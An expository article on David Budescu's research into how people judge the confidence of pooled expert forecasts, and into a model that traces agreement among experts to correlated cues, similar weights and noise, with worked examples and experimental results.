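# David Budescu on confidence in pooled expert opinion and why experts' judgments are correlated

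## Why correlated experts add less than independent ones

David Budescu is a psychologist who studies how people judge probabilities and make decisions when their information is vague or incomplete. He held posts at the University of Haifa and the University of Illinois before taking a chair in psychometrics and quantitative psychology at Fordham University, according to Fordham's *Anastasi Lecture 2008* (2008). Part of his work concerns people who must combine several expert opinions into one. In 2000, he and Adrian Rantilla asked what makes such a person confident in the pooled opinion. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Stephen Broomell and Budescu (2009), derives a formula that traces agreement among experts to five sources.

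Confidence in pooled opinion and correlation among experts are related questions because most people take agreement as a sign of quality. Later experiments cited by Broomell and Budescu found that people were highly confident in consensus opinions. But experts can agree because each of them has found the right answer, or because they have all read the same report, in which case a tenth opinion adds very little.

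### Cues, advisers and a decision maker

Magazine publishers need to know how many pages of advertising they will sell in a year because budgets and editorial space depend on it. In *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, Ashton and Ashton (1985) asked 13 executives, managers and sales staff at Time, Inc., all of whom worked for magazines other than *Time*, to forecast *Time*'s yearly advertising pages. Each person made 42 forecasts, one as of the end of each of the first three quarters of every year from 1965 to 1978. The cases came in random order with the years removed. For each case, every forecaster saw the same five facts: the quarter, the number of advertising pages in that quarter, the number of those that were for liquor, the number that were for cars, and the number of pages advertisers had so far committed to for the whole year.

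Each of those five facts is a cue, a piece of information that helps predict the outcome. The 13 forecasters are advisers (also called experts or judges in Budescu's papers), and a publisher who combined their 13 numbers into one estimate would be the decision maker. The overlap between advisers is the degree to which they base their forecasts on the same cues, and here it is about as high as it can be. The cues are also correlated with each other, because a quarter with many car advertisements tends to have many advertisements overall. The average of these correlations is called the inter-cue correlation.

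Correlation measures how closely two series of numbers move together. It is 1 when they always rise and fall in proportion, 0 when there is no straight-line relation between them, and −1 when one always falls in proportion as the other rises. The validity of an adviser's forecasts is their correlation with the true outcome over many cases, and a cue's validity is defined the same way. The inter-judge correlation is the correlation between two advisers' forecasts over the same cases. None of these measures detects a constant bias, so an adviser whose forecasts are always exactly 200 pages too high has a validity of 1. Confidence is how sure the decision maker feels about the combined estimate, and it can be high when the estimate is poor.

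Averaging helps because errors can cancel. Suppose four advisers each typically miss by 200 pages, and their errors are independent. Some will be too high where others are too low. The typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of advisers, so the average of all four will typically miss by 100 pages. But if all four read too much into the same jump in liquor advertising, their estimates will all be too high, and averaging won't reduce the error they share.

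The Time, Inc. forecasts fell between these extremes. A single forecaster was wrong by 10.52% on average. Averaging two forecasters reduced the error to 8.89%, five to 7.69% and all 13 to 7.19%, so most of the improvement came from the first five. If the errors had been fully independent, averaging 13 forecasters would have reduced the error to about 2.9%. Pooling was still worthwhile, mainly as protection against relying on a poor forecaster. The worst individual was off by 20.24%, while even the worst possible group of eight did slightly better than the average individual.

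### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, quantified this loss by asking how many independent advisers would leave the decision maker with the same uncertainty as a given panel of dependent ones.

The simplest case has J advisers who are equally precise, each with error variance σ², and any two of whom have errors that correlate at ρ. The variance of their average error is then

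σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J.

With independent errors ρ is zero, and a panel of n advisers has an average error with variance σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the equivalent number of independent experts:

n = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0, n equals J, and if ρ is 1, n equals 1 however many people the decision maker consults. For values in between, n rises towards a ceiling of 1/ρ as J grows. Ten advisers whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can raise that only to 3.3. At 0.6, ten advisers are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and the ceiling is 1.7. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low". In *Question the Consensus of Experts*, the INSEAD decision scientist Anil Gaba gives managers a similar rule of thumb, that ten similar experts may carry the information of two or three independent sources.

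Robin Hogarth had approached the problem from the side of validity in a 1978 note on aggregating opinions. He wanted to know how well the plain average of J forecasts would correlate with the truth. Put all the forecasts on a common scale with variance 1. The average forecast then has the same covariance with the outcome as a typical member's forecast does, but it varies less, because the members' idiosyncrasies partly cancel. Its variance is [1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J, where ρ is now the average inter-judge correlation. Dividing the covariance by the smaller standard deviation gives

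group validity = individual validity × √( J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ] ).

Broomell and Budescu call the square root the efficacy of the group. It is the validity of the average forecast divided by the average validity of the members, so an efficacy of 1.2 means that the average correlates with the truth 20% more strongly than a typical member does. For advisers with an individual validity of 0.5, Hogarth's formula gives these group validities:

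| Number of advisers | Forecasts correlate at 0.6 | Forecasts correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Ceiling | 0.645 | 0.91 |

When advisers' judgments correlate at 0.6, increasing the group from five advisers to 100 raises its validity by about 0.04. Two advisers whose judgments correlate at 0.3 do nearly as well as ten whose judgments correlate at 0.6.

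The best person to add to a panel need not be the best forecaster available. If an adviser with a validity of 0.6 is joined by a second who is just as good but whose forecasts correlate with the first one's at 0.9, the pair's validity is 0.62. A weaker second adviser, with a validity of 0.5 but a correlation of only 0.3 with the first, raises it to 0.68. Hogarth also concluded that new members are worth more when they lower the group's average correlation than when they merely have the highest validity. Robert Ashton tested the formula in 1986, and Broomell and Budescu report that its main predictions held even where the data violated some of its assumptions.

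### Correlated forecasts and correlated errors

The two formulas contain the same expression, and Broomell and Budescu describe them as essentially equivalent, with the equivalent number of independent experts equal to the square of efficacy. The algebra would be right if ρ stood for the same quantity in both formulas, but it stands for different ones. Clemen and Winkler built their model on "a joint distribution of estimation errors", so their ρ is the correlation between advisers' errors. Hogarth's ρ is the correlation between the forecasts themselves, which can be correlated simply because they all track the true value.

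Advisers' forecasts can be substantially correlated even when their errors are independent. Suppose each adviser's forecast equals the true value plus a private error, independent of everyone else's, and the errors vary as much as the true value does. Half of the variance in each forecast then comes from the true value, which all the advisers share, and half comes from private error, so any two advisers' forecasts correlate at 0.5.

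Each adviser in this panel has a validity of 0.71. In Hogarth's formula, ρ is the correlation between forecasts, here 0.5. The formula gives a validity of 0.95 for the average of ten advisers, and this correctly approaches 1 as the panel grows, because the advisers' private errors cancel and leave only the truth. In Clemen and Winkler's formula, ρ is the correlation between errors, here 0, so the formula correctly gives ten advisers the value of ten independent ones. Putting the forecast correlation of 0.5 into Clemen and Winkler's formula is a mistake that makes the ten appear to be worth only 1.8 independent advisers. A decision maker who believed this would stop asking for opinions while more of them would still bring real gains.

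A second panel might also have forecasts that correlate at 0.5, but members with a validity of only 0.35, because most of what they share is a misleading cue. Efficacy is the same in both panels, with a ceiling of 1.41. At that ceiling, the first panel's average matches the truth, while the second's has a validity of only about 0.5. A decision maker can't tell the two panels apart just by seeing that the advisers agree; someone has to compare their past forecasts with what happened.

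Some agreement is unavoidable among good forecasters. If five advisers each had a validity of 0.5 and their forecasts were uncorrelated, Hogarth's formula would give the group a validity of 1.12. No such panel can exist, because validity is a correlation and can't exceed 1. In a large panel with the same individual validity, the average correlation between judges must be at least 0.25, and this minimum rises with the square of the validity.

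Agreement alone therefore proves neither redundancy nor accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert panels on questions whose answers later became known and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

### Correlations in older field studies

Researchers had been reporting high correlations among experts for decades before Broomell and Budescu wrote. Broomell and Budescu list an average correlation of 0.60 among the 13 Time, Inc. staff, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and 0.76 to 0.79 among physicians estimating patients' chances of surviving intensive care. They took these figures to suggest that in many cases consulting many experts is not worthwhile.

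The list mixes the two kinds of correlation, however. The economic figures come from *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986), which studied forecasts of growth in US gross national product (GNP) from four large econometric models between 1971 and 1982. The range of 0.82 to 0.96 covers 48 correlations between the models' errors. Error correlations are what the formula for the equivalent number of independent experts requires, and with values this high, the four models are equivalent to only 1.03 to 1.16 independent ones. Averaging the forecasts also improved accuracy only slightly. For nominal GNP one quarter ahead, the four models missed the growth rate by 3.76 percentage points on average, and the mean of their forecasts missed by 3.55. The modellers need not have copied one another for this to happen. An oil shock that nobody could foresee affects all four forecasts at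 once, and averaging cannot remove a shared error, whatever its cause.

Clemen and Winkler tried to recover some of the loss by estimating the correlations and weighting the models accordingly, but the resulting forecasts were less accurate than a simple average, which had a mean absolute error 9.2% lower over the whole study. When errors correlate so strongly, small changes in the estimated correlations produce erratic weights, some of them negative. In one extreme case, the four models forecast growth of between 3.3% and 8.5% and the true figure was 6.8%, but the weighted combination was −9.0%. This is a good practical reason to study the simple average, as Hogarth did.

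If the medical figures are correlations between forecasts, the ceiling on efficacy is about 1.13 to 1.15, so even an unlimited number of such physicians would improve on the validity of a typical one by no more than about 15%.

For the Time, Inc. staff, the correlation of 0.60 between forecasts can be roughly compared with the correlation between errors. The latter can be estimated from the accuracy figures in Ashton and Ashton, assuming that percentage errors shrink in the same proportion as standard deviations. Averaging all 13 advisers cut the error from 10.52% to 7.19%, as much as averaging 2.1 independent advisers would, which implies an error correlation of about 0.42. With that value, the formula predicts an error of 8.87% for two advisers and 7.72% for five, close to the 8.89% and 7.69% that the Ashtons observed. With 0.60, it predicts 8.4% for the full group, well above the actual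 7.19%. Some of the agreement among the 13 came from following real changes in *Time*'s advertising, which did not make the average less accurate.

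## What makes a decision maker confident in pooled opinion

A publisher with only the 13 Time, Inc. forecasts would have to decide how much to trust their average. Budescu and Rantilla (2000), in *Confidence in aggregation of expert opinions*, modelled how confident such a decision maker would be in the combined estimate. In their model, a single decision maker receives J advisers' forecasts of the probability of a one-off event. The advisers are interchangeable, meaning that all forecast equally well and none has more information than the others.

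Budescu (2010), in *Confidence in Aggregation of Opinions from Multiple Sources*, reduced the model to two principles. People combine forecasts by simple averaging, and their confidence in the average falls as its perceived variance rises. Perceived variance is how unreliable the decision maker believes the average to be, which may differ from its actual unreliability. The model does not specify how steeply confidence falls, so its predictions are ordinal. They rank panels by the confidence each should inspire but don't quantify the differences.

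### Five influences on confidence

Budescu and Rantilla expected confidence to depend on the number of advisers, the total number of cues, the fraction of the cues available to each adviser, the overlap between advisers and the range of their forecasts. More advisers and more cues should both raise confidence, since private errors are more likely to cancel and the panel as a whole has more information. A wider range should lower it, because widely spread forecasts are a visible sign of unreliability.

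The effects of the fraction and the overlap are harder to work out. Suppose there are six cues, each equal to the true value plus an independent error of about 10 points, and three advisers who each report the average of the cues they see. If each adviser has two cues that nobody else has, the average of the three forecasts is the average of all six cues, and its typical error is 4.1 points. If each adviser instead sees four cues, so that every cue reaches two advisers, each forecast is typically more accurate, but the forecasts share some of their errors. Their average is still the average of all six cues, with the same typical error of 4.1 points.

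Overlap brings the forecasts closer together. A decision maker who estimated the error from their spread alone would get about 4.1 points for the panel without overlap and 2.0 for the panel with it, so the overlap makes the panel look twice as precise without improving it. Whether decision makers become more or less confident as overlap grows therefore depends on whether they consider where the forecasts came from or only how far apart they are.

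Two experiments by Budescu and Rantilla supported the model's main ordinal predictions. Later studies have repeatedly found the effect of agreement. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) lists three papers by Budescu and his co-authors, published between 2000 and 2007, among the studies in which participants had more confidence in advisers' estimates, or relied on them more, when the estimates were closer together.

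### Averaging or Bayes' rule

The assumption that people average needed a separate test, because averaging is often the wrong way to combine probabilities. Suppose a decision maker thinks an event is as likely as not, and two advisers with separate evidence both put it at 70%. Averaging their forecasts gives 70%. But a 70% forecast means odds of 7 to 3, so under Bayes' rule the first adviser's evidence multiplies the decision maker's even odds by 2.33. The second adviser's evidence is new, so it multiplies the odds by 2.33 again, giving odds of about 5.4 to 1, or a probability of about 84%.

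If the two advisers had read the same evidence, the second multiplication would count it twice, and 70% would be the right answer. The estimate should also stay at 70% if everyone had thought the event 70% likely to begin with, because neither forecast would add any information. If the advisers shared only some of their evidence, the correct estimate would lie between the results of the two rules. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) models this for a whole group, where the best adjustment beyond the average depends on how much information the forecasters share.

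Budescu and Yu (2006), in *To Bayes or Not to Bayes?*, compared averaging with a naive version of Bayes' rule that treats advisers as independent even when they are not. Participants made many decisions, each with forecasts from two or three advisers who had access to several cues. The dependence between the cues and the pattern of overlap varied.

Overall, averaging came closest to what participants did, though they did not rely on it exclusively. When advisers disagreed, participants were less confident, and a simple average predicted their estimates well. Averaging fit worst when the forecasts were extreme and highly consistent with each other. Participants were then more confident, and their estimates were more in line with the naive Bayesian rule.

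Mistakes are also easy to make in those cases. Going beyond the average is justified when the advisers' evidence is independent, but participants tended to do it when the advisers agreed. Advisers who share most of their cues also usually agree, and for them the plain average may already be about right.

### Advisers who differ in information and accuracy

Real advisers are seldom equally informed or equally accurate. Budescu, Rantilla and colleagues (2003), in *The effects of asymmetry among advisors on the aggregation of their opinions*, extended the model to panels in which some advisers had more cues than others, or a better record of past forecasts. In two experiments that gave participants this information, a weighted average described their final estimates, and the weights depended on both the advisers' number of cues and their past records.

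The extended model also predicts that confidence rises as advisers become more unequal, and the results supported this. Having more confidence in a mixed panel than in a uniform one can be reasonable. If two independent advisers each typically miss by 10 points, their average typically misses by 7.1. If one typically misses by 6 points and the other by 14, the plain average does slightly worse, at 7.6, but weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its error variance reduces the typical error to 5.5. This gain depends on knowing which adviser is better, which is why the record of past forecasts matters.

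### Correlated cues and system neglect

Advisers can duplicate each other's information even when they share no cues. Suppose one doctor relies on a patient's temperature and another on a blood marker of inflammation. Fever and inflammation usually rise together, so the second opinion adds less than it appears to. A decision maker who understood this would be less confident in a panel when the cues were highly correlated, and Budescu's model predicts this lower confidence.

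Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, tested the prediction in three studies that varied how well the cues predicted the outcome and how strongly they correlated with each other. Most of the model's predictions held, but this one failed because participants' confidence did not respond to how strongly the cues were correlated. The best predictors of confidence were how predictable participants thought the event was, how much the advisers agreed, and how confident the advisers said they were. The failure matters in practice because, as Budescu and Yu point out, confidence predicts whether a decision maker will accept the combined estimate and act on it.

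They explained the result by system neglect, Massey and Wu's 2005 hypothesis that people pay too much attention to the signals in front of them and too little to the system that produces those signals. Here the signals are the forecasts, how far apart they are, and how confident the advisers say they are. The system is the set of cues behind the forecasts and the correlations between them. A decision maker can see the signals directly but usually has to infer the system.

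Neglect may be only part of the explanation. Correlated cues tend to bring advisers' forecasts closer together, which by itself should make a decision maker more confident. If some participants also realised that the cues were redundant and became less confident, the two effects could partly cancel, and confidence would look unresponsive to the correlation.

If the system is hard to see, making it visible should help. Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested this using an imaginary company tennis retreat. Participants estimated a doubles team's chances of winning after hearing from one scout, then again after hearing from a second. The instructions made clear that the organisers had paired teammates at random, so one player's skill was unrelated to the other's. In some matches both scouts had watched both players, while in others each scout had watched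 a different player, so their evidence was clearly separate.

In the first study, with 241 participants, the two scouts always gave identical forecasts, such as 70% and 70%. After hearing the second scout, participants moved their estimates further towards certainty by an average of 0.38 steps on a 9-point scale when the scouts' evidence was separate, and by 0.22 steps when it was the same. In a second study, with 238 participants, the two forecasts differed slightly, and the averages were 0.36 and 0.22. People can therefore adjust their confidence in the right direction when evidence is independent.

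The response was small, though. Separate evidence added only 0.16 steps to the adjustment in the first study. The scale ran from "terrible chance" to "excellent chance", so it does not translate exactly into probabilities, but if its steps are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the Bayesian move from 70% to 84% is about one step. The scouts' wording had a larger effect than independence. Participants moved by 0.45 steps when the scouts used phrases such as "rather likely" and by 0.15 when they gave percentages. Independence also had no reliable effect on the size of adjustments when both scouts thought the team would probably lose. The task was very easy, with two advisers of apparently equal standing and nothing else to keep track of, and Strueder and Windschitl suspect that people would pay less attention to independence as the number of advisers grows.

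### Five forecasts from one report

An example shows why ignoring the system is a mistake. Suppose two panels of five people forecast turnout in an election, and both panels' forecasts average 71 per cent. The members of the first panel have all read the same polling report, and they forecast 70, 70, 71, 72 and 72 per cent. The members of the second have each gathered separate evidence, and they forecast 60, 66, 71, 76 and 82 per cent.

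A decision maker with some statistical training might calculate the standard error of each average, which is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by the square root of their number. It is 0.4 points for the panel with the shared report and 3.8 points for the panel with separate evidence. By this measure, the first panel's average is almost nine times as precise.

But that formula holds only for independent errors. If the report is wrong by 10 points, the first panel's average will miss by about 10 points too. The other panel's 3.8 points is a fair estimate of its error if its separate sources share no bias. The panel that looks more precise is then much less accurate. It is the less accurate panel whenever the report's typical error exceeds about 3.8 points. Someone who knew that all five had read the same report could allow for the report's error only with some idea of how reliable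 it was.

Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, showed theoretically that a person whose only error is ignoring correlation will always give correlated signals too much weight. This need not hold for someone who is also prone to overprecision, the tendency to take signals in general to be more precise than they are. Such a person overrates independent signals too, so they need not favor the correlated ones.

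Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, argued that people make both mistakes in the turnout example. They underestimate the value of independent opinions that seem to conflict, and they put some trust in a "spurious consensus" among opinions that were never independent. At a 2008 conference, Yaniv and colleagues reported that participants in the experiments made more accurate judgments when they used independent opinions, but were more confident when they used dependent opinions that agreed. This is worse than if they had been equally confident in both cases.

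### When agreement is good evidence

People have reason to take agreement into account. Pfänder and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that agreement is evidence of accuracy when advisers are independent and have no systematic bias. If every estimate comes from a normal distribution centred on the correct answer, more competent advisers have narrower distributions. Estimates that lie close together suggest that the distributions are narrow, and therefore that the advisers are competent and their average is near the truth. Even someone who knows nothing about the subject or the advisers can make this inference.

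The researchers checked the argument by simulating about 990,000 advisers, who gave estimates on a scale from 1,000 to 2,000. The standard deviation of an adviser's estimates ranged from 1 for the most competent to 1,000 for the least. They sorted the advisers into groups at random and compared each group's level of agreement with its accuracy. Groups that agreed more were more accurate, whatever their size and however competence was distributed in the population. Their members also tended to be more competent, though this link was very weak in some populations because a poor adviser can land near the right answer by luck. Simulations in which advisers chose between a few options gave the same pattern.

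This is consistent with the turnout example, because every simulated adviser's estimates centred on the truth, so a shared error like that of the polling report could not arise. Pfänder and colleagues tested whether participants in Britain rely on agreement less when advisers are not independent or unbiased.

In their first experiment, 200 people saw sets of three or ten estimates from players of unfamiliar games. The researchers stressed that the players had worked independently. They drew the convergent sets from a distribution with a standard deviation of 20 and the divergent sets from one with a standard deviation of 150. Participants guessed the correct answer and rated their confidence in it on a 7-point scale. Average confidence was 4.56 for convergent estimates and 3.19 for divergent ones. Participants also rated the players as more competent when their estimates converged (4.75 versus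 3.52), which was sensible given what they knew about the players.

Another 200 people saw only convergent estimates. They read that the players behind one set had worked independently, and that the players behind the other had discussed the game at length before answering. The researchers expected less confidence after discussion, but confidence was slightly higher for the players who had talked (4.03) than for the independent players (3.78). Participants may have neglected dependence, but the researchers point out that groups often do better after discussion, including on numerical estimates. If so, participants had no reason to trust the estimates less. The instructions described the discussion openly, so the result doesn't fit well with the idea that people overlook dependence only when it is hidden.

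Other experiments disagree on whether people value others' opinions less when those opinions are not independent. One earlier study found that they did, and another found no difference. *Social influence and informational independence* set out to reconcile the two with a preregistered study of 200 participants, and found that people were not sensitive to dependence among others' opinions.

Participants reacted more strongly to a motive for bias. In the third experiment by Pfänder and colleagues, 199 people rated the accuracy of three experts' predictions about the future value of a stock. Among participants who read that the experts were independent and had nothing to gain, agreement among the experts raised perceived accuracy by 1.88 points on the 7-point scale, from 3.40 to 5.28. Others read that all three experts had invested in the stock and would profit if people believed it would reach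 the value around which their predictions were centred. For these participants, agreement raised perceived accuracy by only 0.89 points, about half as much. Even that increase was generous, since three people with the same financial reason to name a figure might name it regardless of what they believed.

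## Why experts' judgments are correlated

People give a lot of weight to agreement among experts, so its causes matter. The decision analyst Peter Morris pointed out in 1986 that most experts work from roughly the same data, have similar training and hear one another's views in public reports and open discussion. Robert Winkler had listed similar causes in 1981. Broomell and Budescu found no overall model of these causes, so they derived one that predicts how strongly two experts' judgments will correlate.

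### A forecast as a weighted average

In the model, an adviser takes a weighted average of the cues, and random error then shifts the result:

forecast = w₁ × cue 1 + w₂ × cue 2 + … + error.

The weights show how much importance the adviser gives to each cue. None is negative, and they sum to one. The error covers anything that makes an adviser inconsistent, such as misreading a cue or combining the cues carelessly. It averages zero, and one adviser's errors are unrelated to another's. Every adviser has access to all the cues but can ignore any of them by giving it a weight of zero. The set-up resembles Egon Brunswik's lens model, which psychologists use to study how well a person's judgments match the world, but Broomell and Budescu mainly compare advisers with each other.

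They also put all cues on a common scale with variance 1 and assume that every pair of cues has the same correlation, c. When the correlations between real cues differ, c is their average and the model is an approximation.

The correlation between two advisers then depends on two sums. Let Q be the sum of an adviser's squared weights. With N cues, Q is 1/N for an adviser who weights them all equally and 1 for an adviser who uses only one. Because the weights sum to one, the variance of the error-free forecast works out as Q + c(1 − Q). For two advisers, multiply their weights on each cue and add up the products to get S, which is 0 if they have no cue in common. The covariance between their forecasts is S + c(1 − S). Their errors add nothing to this covariance, but they do multiply the variance of each forecast by 1 + δ, where δ is the noise-to-signal ratio. If the two advisers are equally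 noisy and have equally uneven weights, then

inter-judge correlation = [S + c(1 − S)] / ([Q + c(1 − Q)] × (1 + δ)).

Broomell and Budescu express both sums through the number of cues, the variance v of an adviser's weights and the correlation r between the two advisers' weights:

Q = 1/N + (N − 1)v and S = 1/N + (N − 1)vr.

The five parameters are the inter-cue correlation (c), the number of cues (N), the similarity of the advisers' weights (r), the unevenness of those weights (v) and noise (δ). Broomell and Budescu conclude that the first three raise the inter-judge correlation and the last two lower it. Correlated cues raise it because advisers who rely on different cues still receive similar information. Uneven weights lower it because advisers who rely heavily on a few cues can differ more in which cues they favor.

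Whether more cues raise or lower the correlation between two advisers' judgments depends on how the weights change as cues are added. If the variance of the weights stays fixed, the formula gives a lower correlation with more cues, unless the two advisers' weights are identical. It may be more natural to assume that advisers rank the cues and weight them in proportion to rank, so that five cues get weights from 1/15 to 5/15. Suppose two such advisers have weights that correlate at 0.5 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 1/9. Going from four cues to 20 changes their correlation only slightly, raising it from 0.88 to 0.89 if the cues correlate at 0.5 and lowering it from 0.83 to 0.80 if the cues are uncorrelated.

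### Two doctors and four test results

Suppose two doctors use four test results to estimate patients' chances of recovery. Every pair of results correlates at 0.5, and each doctor's noise-to-signal ratio is 1/9.

If both doctors weight all four results equally, their judgments differ only because of noise and correlate at 1/(1 + 1/9), or 0.90. If one doctor judged the same patients twice, the two sets of judgments would also correlate at 0.90, so with this much noise no two doctors can be expected to agree more closely.

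If each doctor averages only two results and they have one in common, Q is 1/2 and S is 1/4, so the covariance is 0.625 and the error-free variance is 0.75. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 0.83, which noise reduces to 0.75. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

| Test results each doctor uses | Inter-judge correlation |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.90 |
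| The same two | 0.90 |
| Two each, one in common | 0.75 |
| Two each, none in common | 0.60 |
| One each, none in common | 0.45 |

When two doctors each average two test results and have no result in common, their judgments still correlate at 0.60, entirely because the test results are correlated.

Perfect agreement requires advisers who make no random errors and who also have either identical weights or perfectly correlated cues. Unless some cues correlate negatively, zero correlation requires advisers who share no cues and whose cues are uncorrelated. Broomell and Budescu expect both cases to be very rare. That is a safe expectation for perfect agreement, since few people give exactly the same answers when they judge the same cases twice. Zero correlation seems more likely outside the model, where specialists may each gather their own data and share no cues. But their data would still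 have to be uncorrelated, which is unusual for cues that all predict the same outcome.

### Which cause matters most

Broomell and Budescu compared how much a slight increase in each parameter changes the inter-judge correlation. Over most of the range they examined, the inter-cue correlation had a larger effect than either the similarity or the unevenness of the weights, and the difference grew with the number of cues.

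They also simulated four groups of 1,000 advisers. All had eight cues that correlated at 0.5 and agreed on which four mattered most, but the order within each half was random. Each group used a different rule to turn its ordering into weights, and one group used only its top cue. Differences between advisers' weights had little effect on how much they agreed, which the formula explains. With eight such cues, rank-proportional weights and a noise-to-signal ratio of 1/9, advisers with identical weights correlate at 0.90 and advisers with unrelated weights at 0.87. This fits Robyn Dawes's 1979 finding that linear models with crudely chosen weights often predict nearly as well as models with the best weights.

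Correlated cues are thus an important source of agreement among experts. The review *Majority rules* reports that people consistently fail to allow for correlations between advisers' opinions, so decision makers are poorly equipped to discount this agreement.

Although correlation among the cues has a strong marginal effect, much of the agreement in the model comes from the assumption that everyone sees the same cues. Suppose two advisers see five cues, with the same noise as before, and their rank-proportional weights correlate at 0.5. Their forecasts correlate at 0.88 if the cues correlate at 0.5, and at 0.82 if the cues are uncorrelated. Even if the advisers ranked the five cues in exactly opposite orders, their forecasts would correlate at 0.57 with uncorrelated cues. Each forecast is a blend of the same five numbers, and the blends can't differ very much because no weight can be negative.

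Noise can also affect the inter-judge correlation more than correlation among the cues does. In the five-cue example with correlated cues, raising the noise-to-signal ratio from 1/9 to 1/4 lowers it from 0.88 to 0.79, a larger drop than making the cues uncorrelated causes.

The model assumes that advisers do not share errors, which may be too optimistic for people who think alike. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* compared crowds of intuitive and analytical judges who estimated the chances of each outcome in 48 sports matches. The average of ten analytical judges missed the probabilities implied by betting odds by 16.2 points, the average of ten intuitive judges by 14.7, and the average of a mixed crowd of ten by 11.1. Individual analytical judges missed by 21.0 points and individual intuitive judges by 18.9, so the mixed crowd's advantage did not come from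 having more accurate members. The likelier explanation is that people who reason in the same way share some errors, which would raise the correlation between their judgments even if they used different cues.

### Do experts agree because they are right?

Good forecasters are bound to agree to some extent. Broomell and Budescu asked whether this alone could explain the high correlations among experts.

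They began with the lowest correlation that two equally valid advisers can have. If each has validity V, tracking the outcome contributes V² to the correlation between them. The rest of each forecast, which the outcome does not explain, has variance 1 − V² once the forecasts are on a scale with variance 1. The correlation is lowest when these remaining parts are exact opposites, so it can't fall below

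V² − (1 − V²) = 2V² − 1.

This minimum is −0.5 for advisers with a validity of 0.5, and it reaches 0.62 only when validity is 0.9. Broomell and Budescu then calculated where the correlation predicted by their model fell between this minimum and 1. In the cases they examined, with eight cues and a noise-to-signal ratio of 1/9, it was always at least halfway to 1 and usually much closer. They saw only weak support for the idea that experts agree simply because they are right.

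But their benchmark makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. The correlation reaches its minimum only in the odd case where one adviser goes too high whenever the other goes too low. If two advisers agree only because both track the truth, and the remaining parts of their forecasts are unrelated, they correlate at V², which is exactly halfway between the minimum and 1. Accuracy alone would therefore produce a result of one half, and only the part above one half needs another explanation. Many of the model's results are well above it, which supports a weaker conclusion, that accuracy explains some of the agreement among experts, often a good deal of it, and shared cues and similar weights explain the rest.

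Broomell and Budescu also suggest judging advisers' agreement against the quality of their cues. If the cues correlate at 0.5, two advisers whose judgments correlate at about 0.4 are an excellent pair when each cue has a validity of 0.6 or more, because advisers with cues that good would normally agree more. The same two advisers are too similar when each cue has a validity of 0.2 or less.

### A test with fantasy baseball players

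To test the model on real judgments, Broomell and Budescu recruited 16 self-proclaimed baseball experts. All played in fantasy leagues, where contestants assemble imaginary teams of real players and score points from those players' statistics. In an earlier study, the experts had correctly answered an average of 62% of questions about Major League Baseball.

The participants judged how valuable players were from a few of each player's statistics. Broomell and Budescu withheld the players' names so that participants could not use anything else they knew. One group received five batting statistics. Two other groups received four of those five, chosen to make the average correlation among the statistics lower in one group and higher in the other. The last group received five pitching statistics, which were much less correlated.

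Each participant judged 40 players in one session and 40 a few days later, with 20 players appearing in both. Broomell and Budescu used the repeated judgments to estimate each participant's noise. The median noise-to-signal ratio was 0.26, so a typical participant's two judgments of the same players would correlate at about 0.79. Broomell and Budescu inferred the weights by regressing each participant's judgments on the statistics, and then used the model to predict how closely the members of each group would agree.

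| Group | Participants | Cues | Inter-cue correlation | Predicted inter-judge correlation | Observed inter-judge correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 batting | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 batting | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 batting | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 pitching | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The model put the four groups in the right order and predicted each group's average to within 0.08. Its predictions for individual pairs were less accurate, missing by an average of 0.08 across all 25 pairs and 0.11 in group 4, where it predicted the group average almost exactly. Broomell and Budescu attribute the errors partly to cues that were not all equally correlated, especially in group 4.

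With 16 people, a single unusual participant could have shifted a group's result considerably. The model's weights and noise also came from the same judgments it was supposed to explain, so its predictions were not made blind. Given those values, the comparison mainly tests whether people combine cues roughly as a weighted average with private errors. The results suggest they do, at least when the cues are a few numbers on a sheet. A harder test would be to estimate the weights and noise from one set of players and predict agreement on another.

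The experiment gives less support to the claim that inter-cue correlation matters most. Group 2 agreed more than group 1 (0.77 against 0.66) even though its cues were less correlated (0.49 against 0.61). The model predicted this only because it also included the number of cues and the participants' weights and noise.

The participants' judgments were quite accurate, with an average validity of 0.66. If the participants had agreed only because they tracked the players' true value, their judgments would have correlated at about 0.44. The average correlation across the 25 pairs was about 0.75, so a substantial part of their agreement had some other source.

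### Does agreement define expertise?

In many fields nobody can check experts' judgments against a correct answer, so some researchers use agreement as a test of expertise instead. Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that experts should be consistent, should identify and group the cues in the same way, and should weight them similarly. On this view, agreement is a necessary condition of expertise. The pathologists Einhorn studied failed part of the test, because they weighted the features of biopsy slides very differently. Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, still treats agreement between judges as necessary for expertise in judging wine.

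David Weiss and James Shanteau argued in 2003 that agreement between experts is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise. They proposed a measure, now called the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index, that compares each expert's judgments only with that same expert's other judgments. It divides how much a person's judgments vary across cases by how much they vary when the same case is repeated. A good doctor should respond differently to different patients and similarly to the same patient, so a high score suggests expertise, but someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can also score well.

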